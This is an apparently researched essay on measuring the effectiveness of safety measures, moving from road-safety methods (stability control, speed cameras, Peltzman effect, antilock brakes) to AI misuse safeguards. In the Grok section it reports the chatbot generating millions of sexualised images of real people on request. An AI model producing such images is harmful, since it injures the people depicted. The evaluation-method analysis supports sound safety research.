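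### The challenge by af Wåhlberg and Dorn

The most thorough criticism came from af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2024), who pooled 172 estimates from 23 studies in *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control*. They suspected that safety-minded drivers bought ESC first, making it look more effective than it was. Their average crash reductions were about as large as in earlier reviews, but in six of seven crash categories, sampling error could not explain 57% to 87% of the variation between estimates.

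Part of this disagreement arises because researchers defined the crashes that ESC should prevent in different ways, and a narrower definition gives a bigger percentage. In a Canadian study that the meta-analysis covers, ESC prevented 41.1% of the crashes its authors considered sensitive to it. These were 23.7% of all crashes, so the reduction in all crashes was 9.7%. Both figures are correct, but they cover different sets of crashes, so averaging one study's 41% with another's 10% gives a meaningless number. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn also found the same American and Swedish crash data in several publications, so there is less independent evidence than the number of papers suggests.

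Af Wåhlberg and Dorn's direct tests gave little support to their view that selection inflates the estimated benefit of electronic stability control (ESC). If early buyers were safer drivers, the estimates should shrink as ESC spreads to everyone else. They shrank by about 0.45 percentage points a year, which the two researchers regard as very weak support. Comparisons within the same car model gave crash reductions about 14 points larger than comparisons of all cars, although selection should be worse when the cars differ. The researchers had expected this because there is less random variation between matched cars. But random variation should scatter the estimates more widely, and it is not obvious why it would make them smaller.

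The meta-analysis is also a poor test of how much selection remains after adjustment, because it used unadjusted figures from several studies. One was *Effectiveness of electronic stability control on single-vehicle accidents* (2015), by the Danish researchers Lyckegaard, Hels and Bernhoft. The raw odds ratio was 0.40, a reduction of 60%, which the meta-analysis treats as anomalously high. But the researchers also adjusted for the driver's age, sex, experience and seat belt use, and for the car, the road and the light, which gave an odds ratio of 0.69, a reduction of 31%. Nearly half of the apparent effect came from recorded differences between drivers, cars and roads, which is strong evidence that selection matters and that adjustment can remove a good deal of it.

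*The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on fatal crash rates* (af Wåhlberg and Dorn, 2023), a companion paper, avoids selection by using national crash rates, which include every driver regardless of who bought ESC first. Fatal crash rates in the United States from 1991 to 2021 were already falling before ESC arrived, and fell more slowly afterwards. The data were consistent with an effect on rollovers of at most two-thirds of the earlier estimates, and showed no effect on single-vehicle crashes. However, national rates also reflect everything else that changed over those 30 years, and any of those changes could hide a real effect or look like one.

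### The defence

Supporters of ESC had acknowledged some selection bias long before. In *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on crashes*, Høye (2011) combined 12 studies and estimated that ESC prevents about 40% of crashes involving a loss of control. She thought this estimate was somewhat too high, partly because people who drive cars with ESC are probably safer drivers.

After the mandate, NHTSA returned to the question in Webb (2025). *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* examined crashes of every severity from 2013 to 2015 involving 122 models that had switched to standard ESC, a sample no longer limited to luxury cars. ESC reduced the risk that a crash was a single-vehicle rollover by 47.7%, with an interval from 16% to 67%. (Webb also reports 51.6% lower odds, but an odds ratio of 0.516 means the odds were 48.4% lower.) Her weighted counts give a 58% reduction before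 adjusting for the type of vehicle and its speed before the crash, which police had recorded for only about half of the vehicles.

Webb also tried adding the driver's age and sex, and neither made a significant difference. This is only mildly reassuring, because age and sex are rough stand-ins for caution, and police reports do not record a driver's attitude to risk.

The pedestrian results in Kahane's data, which work as a negative control, are more persuasive. A driver who hits a pedestrian has usually not lost control of the car, so ESC should make little difference, whereas careful drivers should hit fewer pedestrians whatever they drive. Kahane found a statistically insignificant 4.7% increase in fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. If unusually careful drivers were the reason for a 60% drop in rollovers, these collisions should have fallen somewhat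 too.

In *Crash risk of ESC-fitted passenger cars*, Koisaari, Kari and colleagues measured crashes per kilometre in Finland and found that ESC cars had 62% fewer at-fault single-vehicle injury crashes. But drivers' general carefulness directly lowers crashes per kilometre, while it partly cancels out in a ratio to control crashes, so the Finnish figure is more vulnerable to selection than the American ones.

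Electronic stability control (ESC) almost certainly works, and af Wåhlberg and Dorn accept that the results generally indicate reductions of more than 30% for some types of crash. They have shown that the published intervals are too narrow, because the intervals account for chance but not for differences in method or in drivers.

### What adjustment and matching leave behind

Matching, like regression, is meant to compare similar cases. It selects cases without the feature that closely resemble those with it and discards the rest. This loses data but makes the comparison easier to inspect. Comparing a model with itself is a kind of matching.

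Neither method can adjust for something that nobody recorded. Both also fail when the groups do not overlap, as with the 2023 cars in the PARTS study, nearly all of which had automatic braking. Adjusting for a consequence of the feature can also bias the estimate. If ESC led people to drive faster, adjusting for speed would remove part of its effect.

Epidemiologists have a way to state how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be, called the E-value. For a relative risk RR above 1:

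E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The E-value for a protective effect uses the reciprocal of the relative risk. A halving of risk is a relative risk of 0.5, so RR is 2 and the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. If an unrecorded trait such as recklessness fully explains the halving, then reckless drivers must be at least 3.4 times as likely to crash, and recklessness must be at least 3.4 times as common among drivers without the feature, if the two ratios are equal. Both ratios are after adjustment for the recorded variables. If one is smaller, the other must be larger. A trait that only doubles the risk could not explain the halving, however unevenly it was spread between the two groups.

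| Estimate | Relative risk | E-value | E-value at the weak end of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal rollovers of cars, same models before and after ESC | 0.40 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Rollovers of all severities, 2013 to 2015 | 0.52 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Danish single-vehicle injury crashes, adjusted | 0.69 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Road departures with lane warning and lane keeping, from PARTS | 0.95 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

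The 4.4 in the top row is fairly convincing because of the study design. Drunk or very reckless drivers may well be several times as likely to roll over, even relative to control crashes, but it is much harder to believe that they are over four times as common among buyers of a model in the year before it gained ESC as in the year after. The lane-keeping estimate is less convincing, since a modest difference between drivers could produce all of it.

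The E-value is the minimum strength a confounder would need to explain away an effect, and a confounder that strong is enough only in the most extreme case. If reckless drivers made up 34% of one group and 10% of the other, and crashed 3.4 times as often as other drivers, they would create an apparent reduction of about 32%, well short of 50%. The E-value also doesn't account for chance or bad records, and a large one doesn't rule out a confounder that strong.

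### How people come to use a guarded model

AI users can choose a different provider, model, price tier or access route, such as a chat application or an API, for every request. People who intend harm have a reason to choose the option with the weakest safeguards. If a developer puts a classifier on one of its two models and misusers move to the other, the model with the classifier will look safer even if the classifier misses most of what it should catch.

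Selection can also make a good safeguard look harmful, as when a developer runs a classifier mostly on new, anonymous accounts. Exempting vetted customers, such as vaccine laboratories, would have the same effect, because almost nobody in the group without the classifier would have bad intentions. Differences in model capability bias the comparison in the same direction, because developers tend to put their strongest safeguards on their most capable models, which are also the most useful to a skilled attacker.

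The E-value is much less reassuring for AI misuse than for road safety. Careful drivers still crash sometimes, but people without harmful intent make no misuse attempts, so the link between intent and the outcome is as strong as it can be. The bias is then limited only by how unevenly intent is spread between the groups. If misusers are twice as common in the unguarded group, the mitigation will appear to halve misuse even if it does nothing. Between open sign-ups and vetted customers, the difference could easily be a hundredfold.

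Matching on account data may mislead when someone other than the account holder is using the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, describes criminals who stole a company's keys for an AI service and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In the logs, the attackers' requests appear to come from a legitimate business customer. A researcher who adjusted for account age and type of customer would count the attackers among the safest users.

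The design that worked best for ESC is also harder to apply to AI models. Corvettes changed little in the years around the switch to ESC, but a new AI model usually brings new abilities, refusal training and classifiers at once. As with a redesigned 4Runner, this makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one change.

### No cases on the strongest models

The misuse cases in the same threat report, from December 2025 to August 2026, involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus versions of Claude. None involved Fable or Mythos-class models, which are Anthropic's most capable, except for one case of illicit distillation, in which somebody collects a model's answers without permission to train another model. In the section on cyberattacks, Anthropic mentions this alongside the models' safeguards, which greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. The lack of other cases doesn't by itself show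 that the safeguards prevented misuse.

The absence of cases may mean that the safeguards work, but several other explanations would produce the same absence. A simple ratio would put the safeguards' effectiveness at 100% and the E-value at infinity, which is absurd for a comparison with no denominators.

| Explanation | How it would leave no cases | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Few people, or only vetted ones, could use the models | Misuse rates among accounts that could use both old and new models |
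| Price | Attackers who send huge numbers of requests chose cheaper models | Misuse rates by model among users who pay the same for either, or who pay nothing because the key is stolen |
| Time since release | The models were available for only part of the period, and investigations take months | Misuse per million requests, by week since each model's release |
| Detection | Misuse happened but nobody noticed it | One detection method run on samples from every model, with human review |
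| Choice of cases | Anthropic published only some of what it found | Counts of all confirmed cases by model, published or not |
| Better safeguards | Attackers tried the models and failed | Blocked and refused attempts by the people behind the known cases |

Release dates and access could greatly affect how often the newest models appear in misuse cases, even if their safeguards did nothing. Suppose a threat report describes 30 independent cases and the newest models handled 5% of all traffic in the period. If people misused every model at the same rate, there would be a 21% chance that none of the cases involved the newest models. If those models had handled 20% of traffic, the chance would be about one in a thousand. The newest models' share of traffic is therefore the most useful missing number, and Anthropic must have it.

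Some explanations are weaker. Undetected misuse is possible, but at least one of Anthropic's tools, Claude's self-assessment, detects more on larger models, which should have produced more cases on the strongest ones. The choice of cases is a concern, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", but an attack with its strongest model would surely have been notable. For cyberattacks, Anthropic also makes the broader statement that it found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos.

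The distillation case shows that at least one person with bad intentions got access. If the safeguards against cyberattacks and biological misuse do not block distillation, the case could also serve as a crude control. The strongest models were misused for distillation but not for cyberattacks or biological misuse, which is the pattern that working safeguards would produce. But this is a single case and a poor control, because someone copying a model has a special reason to choose the best one, whereas a fraudster may find an older model good enough.

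The most informative records would be the histories of the people Anthropic caught. If they first sent their requests to Fable, were refused and then moved to Opus, Fable's safeguards worked, but the misuse continued on another Anthropic model. If they never tried Fable, its safeguards could have kept them from misusing it only if the safeguards' reputation deterred them.

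## Timing: comparing before with after

When a developer replaces a model for everyone at once, the obvious comparison is with the same users a few weeks earlier. Road engineers similarly compare a junction with its own past after they rebuild it or put up a speed camera. This comparison can often mislead because engineers tend to treat sites that have just had a bad year, and such sites usually do better the next year whatever the engineers do.

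### Accident blackspots

If 1,000 identical junctions average four crashes a year each, chance alone will give about 51 of them eight or more crashes in any one year, and those 51 will average 8.7. When engineers then put a warning sign at each of the 51, the average there will fall back to about four the next year even if the signs have no effect, and the signs will seem to have prevented 54% of crashes. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high count to fall next time even if nothing is done. A report for the US Federal Highway Administration, on research that ended in 1991, describes it as one of the most serious problems in accident analysis and attributes it to sites not being chosen at random.

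Real junctions are not identical, so one with 12 crashes is probably both unlucky and more dangerous than average. The Empirical Bayes method estimates how much of each. According to *Crash Frequency Models Part 2* (2021), British researchers introduced it in 1981, and Ezra Hauer refined it in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The method combines the site's own record with the average for similar sites, such as other four-way junctions with traffic lights and about the same traffic:

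expected count = w × average for similar sites + (1 − w) × the site's own count

w = 1 ÷ (1 + k × average for similar sites)

The number k measures how much the underlying danger differs among similar sites, and researchers estimate it from the crash records of many sites. The variance of the counts is the average, which comes from chance, plus k × average², which comes from real differences between sites. The weight w is chance's share of that variance, so a site's own count gets less weight when chance accounts for more of it.

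With an average of 4 and k of 0.25, chance and real differences each contribute a variance of 4, so w is 0.5. A junction with 12 crashes has an expected count of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 8. If it has 8 crashes in the year after engineers install a camera, the camera had no measurable effect, although the raw count fell by a third. If it has 6, the camera prevented an estimated 25% of crashes, compared with the 50% we would get from the raw counts.

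A longer record needs less correction. If the same junction had 36 crashes in three years and similar sites averaged 12, w would drop to 0.25 and the expected count would be 30, or 10 a year. The estimate for a single site is still rough. In the one-year example, the estimate of 8 crashes has a standard deviation of 2, so evaluators add up the results from many sites. They also adjust for changes over time. If crashes at similar untreated sites fell by 10% in the same period, the expected count would be 7.2 instead of 8.

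The Highway Safety Manual's *Appendix to HSM Part C* (2009) includes the method as a standard procedure. The method depends on the comparison sites being similar to the treated one. If engineers chose a junction partly because of a blind bend that the comparison ignores, the junction's true crash rate is higher than the formula estimates, and the correction will be too large.

### Speed cameras with and without the correction

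Britain's national camera programme chose sites partly for their recent record of serious collisions, which produces regression to the mean. The official four-year evaluation, published in 2005, reported that 42% fewer people were killed or seriously injured at camera sites and that injury collisions fell by 22% after allowing for the long-term trend. Neither figure was corrected for how the sites were chosen. In an appendix, an Empirical Bayes correction for a group of urban sites attributed more of the fall in fatal and serious collisions to regression to the mean than to the cameras.

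Norwegian studies that corrected for regression to the mean from the start still found benefits. Elvik (1997) estimated that speed cameras on 64 stretches of road cut injury crashes by 20%. The reduction was 26% on stretches that met the official criteria for a camera and 5% on the others. Høye (2015) used Empirical Bayes to evaluate 223 fixed cameras and found 22% fewer injury crashes from 100 metres before the camera to a kilometre beyond it. For deaths and serious injuries, the overall change was not statistically significant.

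The British and Norwegian figures cover different roads and outcomes, so the difference between them does not measure the size of the error. But together they make it likely that cameras prevent about a fifth of nearby injury crashes, and that raw before-and-after figures greatly exaggerate the cameras' effect on the rarest and worst crashes, whose counts are most affected by chance.

### Trends and comparison groups

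Misuse or crashes may already be rising or falling when a measure arrives. An interrupted time series handles this by fitting a line to the months before the measure, extending it, and comparing it with what happened:

outcome = a + b × month + c × (1 after the measure, otherwise 0) + d × months since the measure

Here b is the earlier trend, c is the sudden jump when the measure starts and d is any change in slope afterwards. Suppose a platform had 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 cases of misuse in the six months before a safeguard and 16, 18, 20, 22, 24 and 26 in the six months after it. If the earlier trend had continued, the second six months would have averaged 27 cases. They averaged 21, so the safeguard cut misuse by 22%, all through an immediate drop of 6 cases a month (c = −6, d = 0). Comparing only the averages before and after, 15 and 21, would make the safeguard seem harmful.

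The same calculation fails badly after a burst. If the sixth month had 40 cases instead of 20, the fitted line would be steep enough to predict an average of 47 cases a month over the next six months. If the safeguard did nothing and cases returned to the old trend, averaging 27 a month, it would appear to have prevented 43% of misuse. Leaving out the burst fixes this example, but only if the analyst can identify the burst months without looking at the result.

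A time series also cannot separate the safeguard's effect from the effect of anything else that happened in the same week. To do that, researchers need a comparison group that went through the same week without the safeguard. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the treated group. If crashes fell from 200 to 150 in a region with new cameras and from 100 to 90 in a neighbouring region without them, the cameras prevented 50 − 10 = 40 crashes. The first region would have had 190 crashes without the cameras, so their effectiveness is 40/190, or 21%.

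This rests on the parallel-trends assumption, that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the measure. When the groups differ in size, "the same amount" could mean the same number or the same percentage. If crashes in the larger region would also have fallen by 10%, as they did in the neighbouring one, the counterfactual is 180 and the effectiveness 17%. Percentages usually make more sense for crashes and misuse, since both tend to grow in proportion to the number of people involved. Researchers check whether the groups moved together before the measure. If they did, that is reassuring but doesn't prove that they would have continued to. A comparison group also doesn't remove regression to the mean if one region got its cameras after a bad year and the other had an ordinary one.

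Park, Lipkovich and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Difference-in-Differences for Causal Learning under Confounding and Outcome Drift*, explain why the assumption is doubtful for online platforms. It requires hidden differences between the groups to have a constant influence over time, but platforms evolve and users change their behaviour. Their alternative uses recorded stand-ins, such as past engagement with unrelated features, for hidden factors such as user intent. It performed well in simulations, but a developer would have to find a stand-in for harmful intent, which is about as hard as finding a control event.

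The comparison is also harder when groups receive a safeguard at different dates, as when a company launches it country by country. In this invented example, misuse would have stayed at 100 in both countries without the safeguard, and the safeguard's effect grows with time.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, safeguard from month 2 | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Country B, safeguard from month 3 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

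From month 1 to month 2, misuse falls by 10 in A and stays level in B, so comparing the two gives the right answer for A's first month with the safeguard. From month 2 to month 3, misuse falls by 10 in B but by 20 in A, where the safeguard is still taking hold. With A as the comparison group, the safeguard seems to have raised misuse in B by 10. The standard regression, which gives each country and each month its own constant, averages the two comparisons and estimates an effect of zero. The method that Callaway and Sant'Anna published in 2021 avoids this error by comparing each country only with countries that do not have the safeguard yet. This leaves no comparison group once every country has the safeguard.

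### Bursts of AI misuse

Part of this applies to AI systems with little change. Monitoring teams act on the accounts with the worst recent record, as engineers do with junctions. Suppose accounts average 0.2 flagged conversations a week and k is 5 because a few accounts are far worse than the rest. Then w is 0.5, and an account with six flags this week should have about three next week if nobody does anything. If the developer warns every such account and their flags halve, the warnings had no effect. A developer could make this correction easily because it can estimate k from millions of accounts, more than any road agency has junctions.

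Empirical Bayes does not suit a burst of misuse across a whole platform. It assumes that a site has a fairly stable level of danger and that crashes happen independently, but misusers copy each other. A trick that spreads on social media can raise misuse tenfold for reasons other than chance, and misuse may then keep growing or fade as people get bored. There also aren't a few hundred similar platforms from which to calculate an average. Nobody can tell from the size of a fad's peak how far it would have fallen on its own.

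New models and their safeguards usually arrive together, so a jump in a time series reflects their combined effect. Because more people use AI every month, counts of misuse usually rise even when a safeguard works. This growth makes the safeguard look less effective than it is, while regression to the mean makes it look more effective. The two errors might cancel out, but a developer has no reason to expect them to.

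### OpenAI and conversations about mental distress

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its guidelines. This is an easier setting for a safeguard because most of these users are not trying to get round it. OpenAI measured the change in three ways and got quite different results. The table shows the percentage fall in unsatisfactory responses, which for the automated tests is calculated from the scores.

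| | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations, compared with the August version of GPT-5 | 65 | 65 | about 80 |
| Difficult conversations rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39 | 52 | 42 |
| Automated tests, compared with the August version of GPT-5 | 89 | 61 | 94 |

The clinicians compared the update with an older model, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the others. They agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of ratings. The automated tests have a flaw related to blackspots. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI built them around cases its existing models had handled badly. If two models each mishandle 10% of conversations, and half of those conversations are the same, the first will fail 100% of a test made only from its own failures and the second will fail 50%. The second model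 will appear to have halved the failures although it is no better.

The figures from real conversations avoid that flaw, because OpenAI did not select those conversations for having gone wrong. Chance is probably a minor worry too. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in only about 0.01% of messages, but ChatGPT has so many users that this is still a large number. OpenAI published neither counts nor confidence intervals, however. A harder problem is that the conversations came from different weeks, so other changes, such as students returning to school between August and October, could have affected the figures. OpenAI also warns that for events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably.

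OpenAI changed several safeguards in those weeks as well as the model. It expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) had announced on 2 September that sensitive conversations would go to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and that parental controls would follow within a month. By 28 September the company was testing the routing, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced in Willison (2025). For self-harm, OpenAI attributes the 65% to "additional safeguards and the improved model". For psychosis and mania, it credits the GPT-5 update. If the psychosis and mania figure covers only the default model, routing may have made that model look better by removing some of the hardest conversations from its October traffic.

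The same OpenAI addendum includes a rough comparison group, the scores for nine kinds of disallowed text that the October work did not target, such as threats and advice on crime. Failures fell in eight of the nine. The median change across all nine was a 26% reduction, and the range ran from 12% more failures (extremism) to 58% fewer (sexual exploitation). On the two older self-harm tests, failures fell by 47% and 44%. Dividing out the median improvement elsewhere, as in difference-in-differences with percentages, leaves a reduction of about a quarter that is specific to self-harm. Users in distress benefit from the general improvement too, but the full 47% overstates what the mental health training achieved.

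OpenAI could have made a better comparison by giving the October model to a random part of its users first and comparing them with the rest during the same days. It could also have run a sample of August conversations through both models, as Williams and colleagues later did in their deployment simulation. OpenAI has since checked whether a later feature called safety summaries made ordinary answers worse, by comparing everyday responses with and without it. Users had no meaningful preference between them. A similar test could measure the benefit.

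### X and Grok's images

The events on X, the social network owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, are closer to a blackspot. On 31 December 2025, Musk posted a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before the post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. X limited image generation through that account to paying subscribers on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ by a day). On 14 January it announced that nobody could use the account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

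Several outside groups took measurements.

| Source of the count | Dates | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | About 65% of images |
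| AI Forensics | 13 and 14 January | People in minimal attire | Under 10% of images |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Sexualised images of real people, made on request and confirmed by a human | About 3% of conversations with an image |

Most of the figures in the last column measure different things, so the fall from 65% to 3% doesn't show that the restrictions cut abuse by 95%. The first three figures describe nearly the same images but range from 41% to 65%. Applied to the 4.4 million images, the Times journalists' definition gives 1.8 million, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated more than 3 million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators* gives a third count, by the researcher Genevieve Oh, of about 6,700 images an hour, or 1.4 million if the rate held for nine days.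 Someone who used the Center's method before a restriction and the journalists' method after it would find a fall of about 40% even if nothing had changed.

Fontana and colleagues decline to draw a conclusion about the trend because all of their data come from after the restrictions and they had no comparable earlier period. They do show that the abuse continued and was concentrated among a small share of users. Of the 839 users behind the 1,526 confirmed cases, 170 accounted for 56% of the cases and nine for 20%. In such data, a drop of a fifth could come from nine people losing interest, so an uncertainty interval that treats each image as an independent event will be much too narrow.

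Only one pair of figures uses the same definition before and after. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reported that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to under 10%, and the research group concluded that X had put some safeguards in place. The second measurement came no later than the day X announced its block, which makes it hard to attribute the fall to the block. X may have begun blocking before the announcement, or the limit to subscribers may have changed who was requesting images.

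Verified accounts, which are mostly paying ones, made 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them after it. If 10% of the verified users' images and 65% of everybody else's had shown people in minimal attire, the overall share would have been 53%. The limit alone would then have lowered it to 10%, even if no requests were blocked. Paying users seem unlikely to have been that much more restrained, but AI Forensics knew which accounts were verified, so a table of the first period's images by account type would show whether they were.

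Counting images instead of shares brings back the problem of regression to the mean. Suppose that after the restrictions, Grok's output had returned to the 311,762 images of the nine days before Musk's post. The restrictions would look 93% effective compared with the peak and 0% effective compared with the earlier nine days. Neither is a sound estimate, because nobody knows how long the craze would have lasted without the restrictions. Musk had also warned on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, French and British authorities opened investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January. Any of these could have discouraged users.

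Daily counts for each type of account would have allowed a much better study, and X could still do one. When X limited image generation to subscribers, nothing changed for subscribers until the wider block five or six days later, so they can serve as a comparison group. If their requests for sexualised images fell as fast as other people's in that period, the craze was fading. If their requests held steady, the difference was due to the limit. Some users will have bought a subscription to keep generating images, so X would need to classify accounts by their status before the limit.

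For the block of 14 January, requests for other picture edits, such as changing a background, could have served as a comparison because the block did not affect them. A fall in these requests would reveal a general decline in interest, although users who came only for the undressing might also stop making other edits. *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that xAI also planned to block such images by location where the law forbids them. Comparing countries could show only what this location block added, since the rule for Grok's account applied worldwide at the same time. The added effect may have been small, because TechSpot (2026) cites a report by The Verge that free accounts in Britain, one of the places covered, could still make these edits.

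The separate Grok app and website are the least useful comparison group. The restrictions did not cover them at first, so people could move there from X. Each person who did would raise the comparison group's count and make the restrictions look more effective than they were.

### A study with a comparison group

Researchers have made a controlled comparison for the same kind of abuse elsewhere. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sexual deepfake sites, shut down. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tracked weekly posts on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. Each site has separate sections for deepfakes and for other pornography,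 which neither event targeted.

The study used a synthetic control, a method related to difference-in-differences. It compares the treated group with a weighted mix of untreated groups, rather than a single one, chosen to match the treated group as closely as possible before the event. The mix's later values serve as the counterfactual. Deepfake posts stayed at or above the counterfactual on all three sites. Requests also rose, as did the number of new contributors in some cases. The law and the shutdown had not reduced this activity on the remaining sites, and some of it had probably moved there from MrDeepfakes.

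The design removes the effects of anything that affects all pornography on a site, such as a holiday or a server crash, but not of things that affect only deepfakes. Image generators improved quickly in 2025, which would have raised deepfake posts faster than other posts even without the law. Matching the earlier months accounts for this growth only if it continued at the same pace. British regulators also began enforcing new duties on all three sites in March 2025, during the matching period. On one of the sites, posts and contributors had started to rise before either event, which may mean that users anticipated the law or that something else was already driving the increase.

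## How drivers and attackers respond to a safeguard

People who lose access to one deepfake site and start posting on another are responding to the measure that shut them out. Drivers also respond to safety features, though more mildly, and researchers have argued since 1975 about how much this reduces the features' benefit.

### Peltzman's argument and the replies

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts for every occupant, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. The economist Sam Peltzman assumed that drivers choose how much risk to take. In his model, driving fast saves time but raises the chance of injury, so drivers will go faster if crashes become less dangerous. Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) concluded that drivers had probably taken more risks since the rules came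 in. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, he found that the rules had not reduced total deaths, because more deaths among pedestrians and other people outside the cars offset the lives saved inside them.

The size of this offset can be written as a single number f:

actual effect = (1 + f) × effect if drivers did not change their behaviour

If f is 0, drivers behave as they did without the feature. If f is −0.5, a feature that should prevent 40% of deaths prevents 20%. Peltzman's result corresponds to an f of −1, at which the feature prevents no deaths, and below −1 the feature increases deaths.

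Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to other research in which belts and the new designs substantially reduced deaths in crashes. Peltzman had worked from trends in published death counts. Reanalysis of his data found numerous errors, and his model failed to predict death rates from before the regulations. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, used similar data and found some offset but much larger engineering benefits. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, used a richer data set and found little or no offset. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, found an offset large enough to matter but could not estimate it precisely. The findings probably vary so much because national totals provide few observations,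 and incomes, drinking and roads changed in the same years.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, instead followed 1,307 individual drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. Of these, 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to get either feature. After adjusting for this, the researchers found no statistically significant effect of either feature on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers trade the added safety for faster trips. The data are too limited to support this. Only 16 of the crashes caused evident injury or worse. About a fifth of the cars had airbags, which engineers expected to prevent 20% of injuries, so airbags working as designed would have reduced that count by about one. The researchers also had no data on how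 fast anyone drove.

Direct observation of drivers gives less support to Peltzman. When Newfoundland enforced a seat belt law, belt use rose from 16% to 77%, while it barely changed in Nova Scotia, which had no law. Observers in both provinces recorded speeds, gaps between cars and how drivers behaved at junctions. Driving changed in much the same way in both, except that Newfoundlanders drove more slowly on expressways after the law. Later studies mostly find that changes in behaviour offset some of a measure's direct benefit in many settings, but less than half of it.

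Some effectiveness estimates already include the offset and others don't, depending on the method. Double pair comparison measures how much a belt helps once a deadly crash happens, so it cannot detect whether belted drivers have more of those crashes. If belts prevent 45% of deaths and belted drivers had 10% more deadly crashes, the net reduction would be 1 − 0.55 × 1.10, or about 40%. Deadly crashes among belted drivers would have to rise by 82% to cancel the benefit, and the Newfoundland observations provide no evidence of a change that large. Estimates for features that prevent crashes, such as stability control, do include drivers' responses, because any extra crashes appear in the records.

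This makes newer features a fair test of whether drivers offset a safeguard's benefit by taking more risks. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2024) compared versions of the same car models in Texas that gained driver assistance, such as automatic braking and lane warnings, in different years. Crashes of all kinds fell by over half and fatal crashes by nearly two thirds, including the effect of any change in how people drove. Those reductions look too large, because PARTS estimated that automatic braking cut only rear-end crashes by 49% and that lane features cut road departures by about 5%, which together cannot halve all crashes. But even a much smaller reduction would rule out a complete offset.

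### Antilock brakes

Antilock brakes are the best-known safety feature that did much better in tests than on the road. In an emergency, many drivers brake so hard that the wheels lock. Locked front wheels prevent steering, and locked rear wheels can make the car spin. An antilock system releases and reapplies the brake on each wheel many times a second, as long as the driver keeps pressing the pedal.

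*The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) describes tests of antilock brakes (ABS) that NHTSA ran in Ohio between 1988 and 1991. In 494 straight-line emergency stops, on surfaces from dry concrete to gravel, no car with ABS switched on began to rotate. With ABS off, cars rotated in 72 of 88 stops on a wet road sealant, the surface where ABS helped most. ABS shortened stopping distances by 5% on dry concrete, 14% on wet asphalt or concrete and 43% on the wet sealant. It lengthened them by 28% on gravel, where locked wheels plough up a heap that helps to stop the car. The test drivers were experts who knew exactly how to use the pedal.

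*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a randomised trial in Munich, a design that is rare in crash research. The researchers wanted to test risk homeostasis, Gerald Wilde's theory that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it. They randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without antilock brakes, which removed selection bias because the drivers did not choose their brakes. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, then studied drivers' acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

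The cabs with antilock brakes crashed about as often as the others, if anything slightly more. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, such as paying less attention because they felt safer. But Evans notes in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that the two groups had different types of crash. The crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented, so the brakes probably reduced harm overall. The trial was also unlikely to detect a modest benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting an 8% reduction in crashes, it would have needed over 2,000 crashes in each group, far more than one city's taxi trial is likely to produce in three years.

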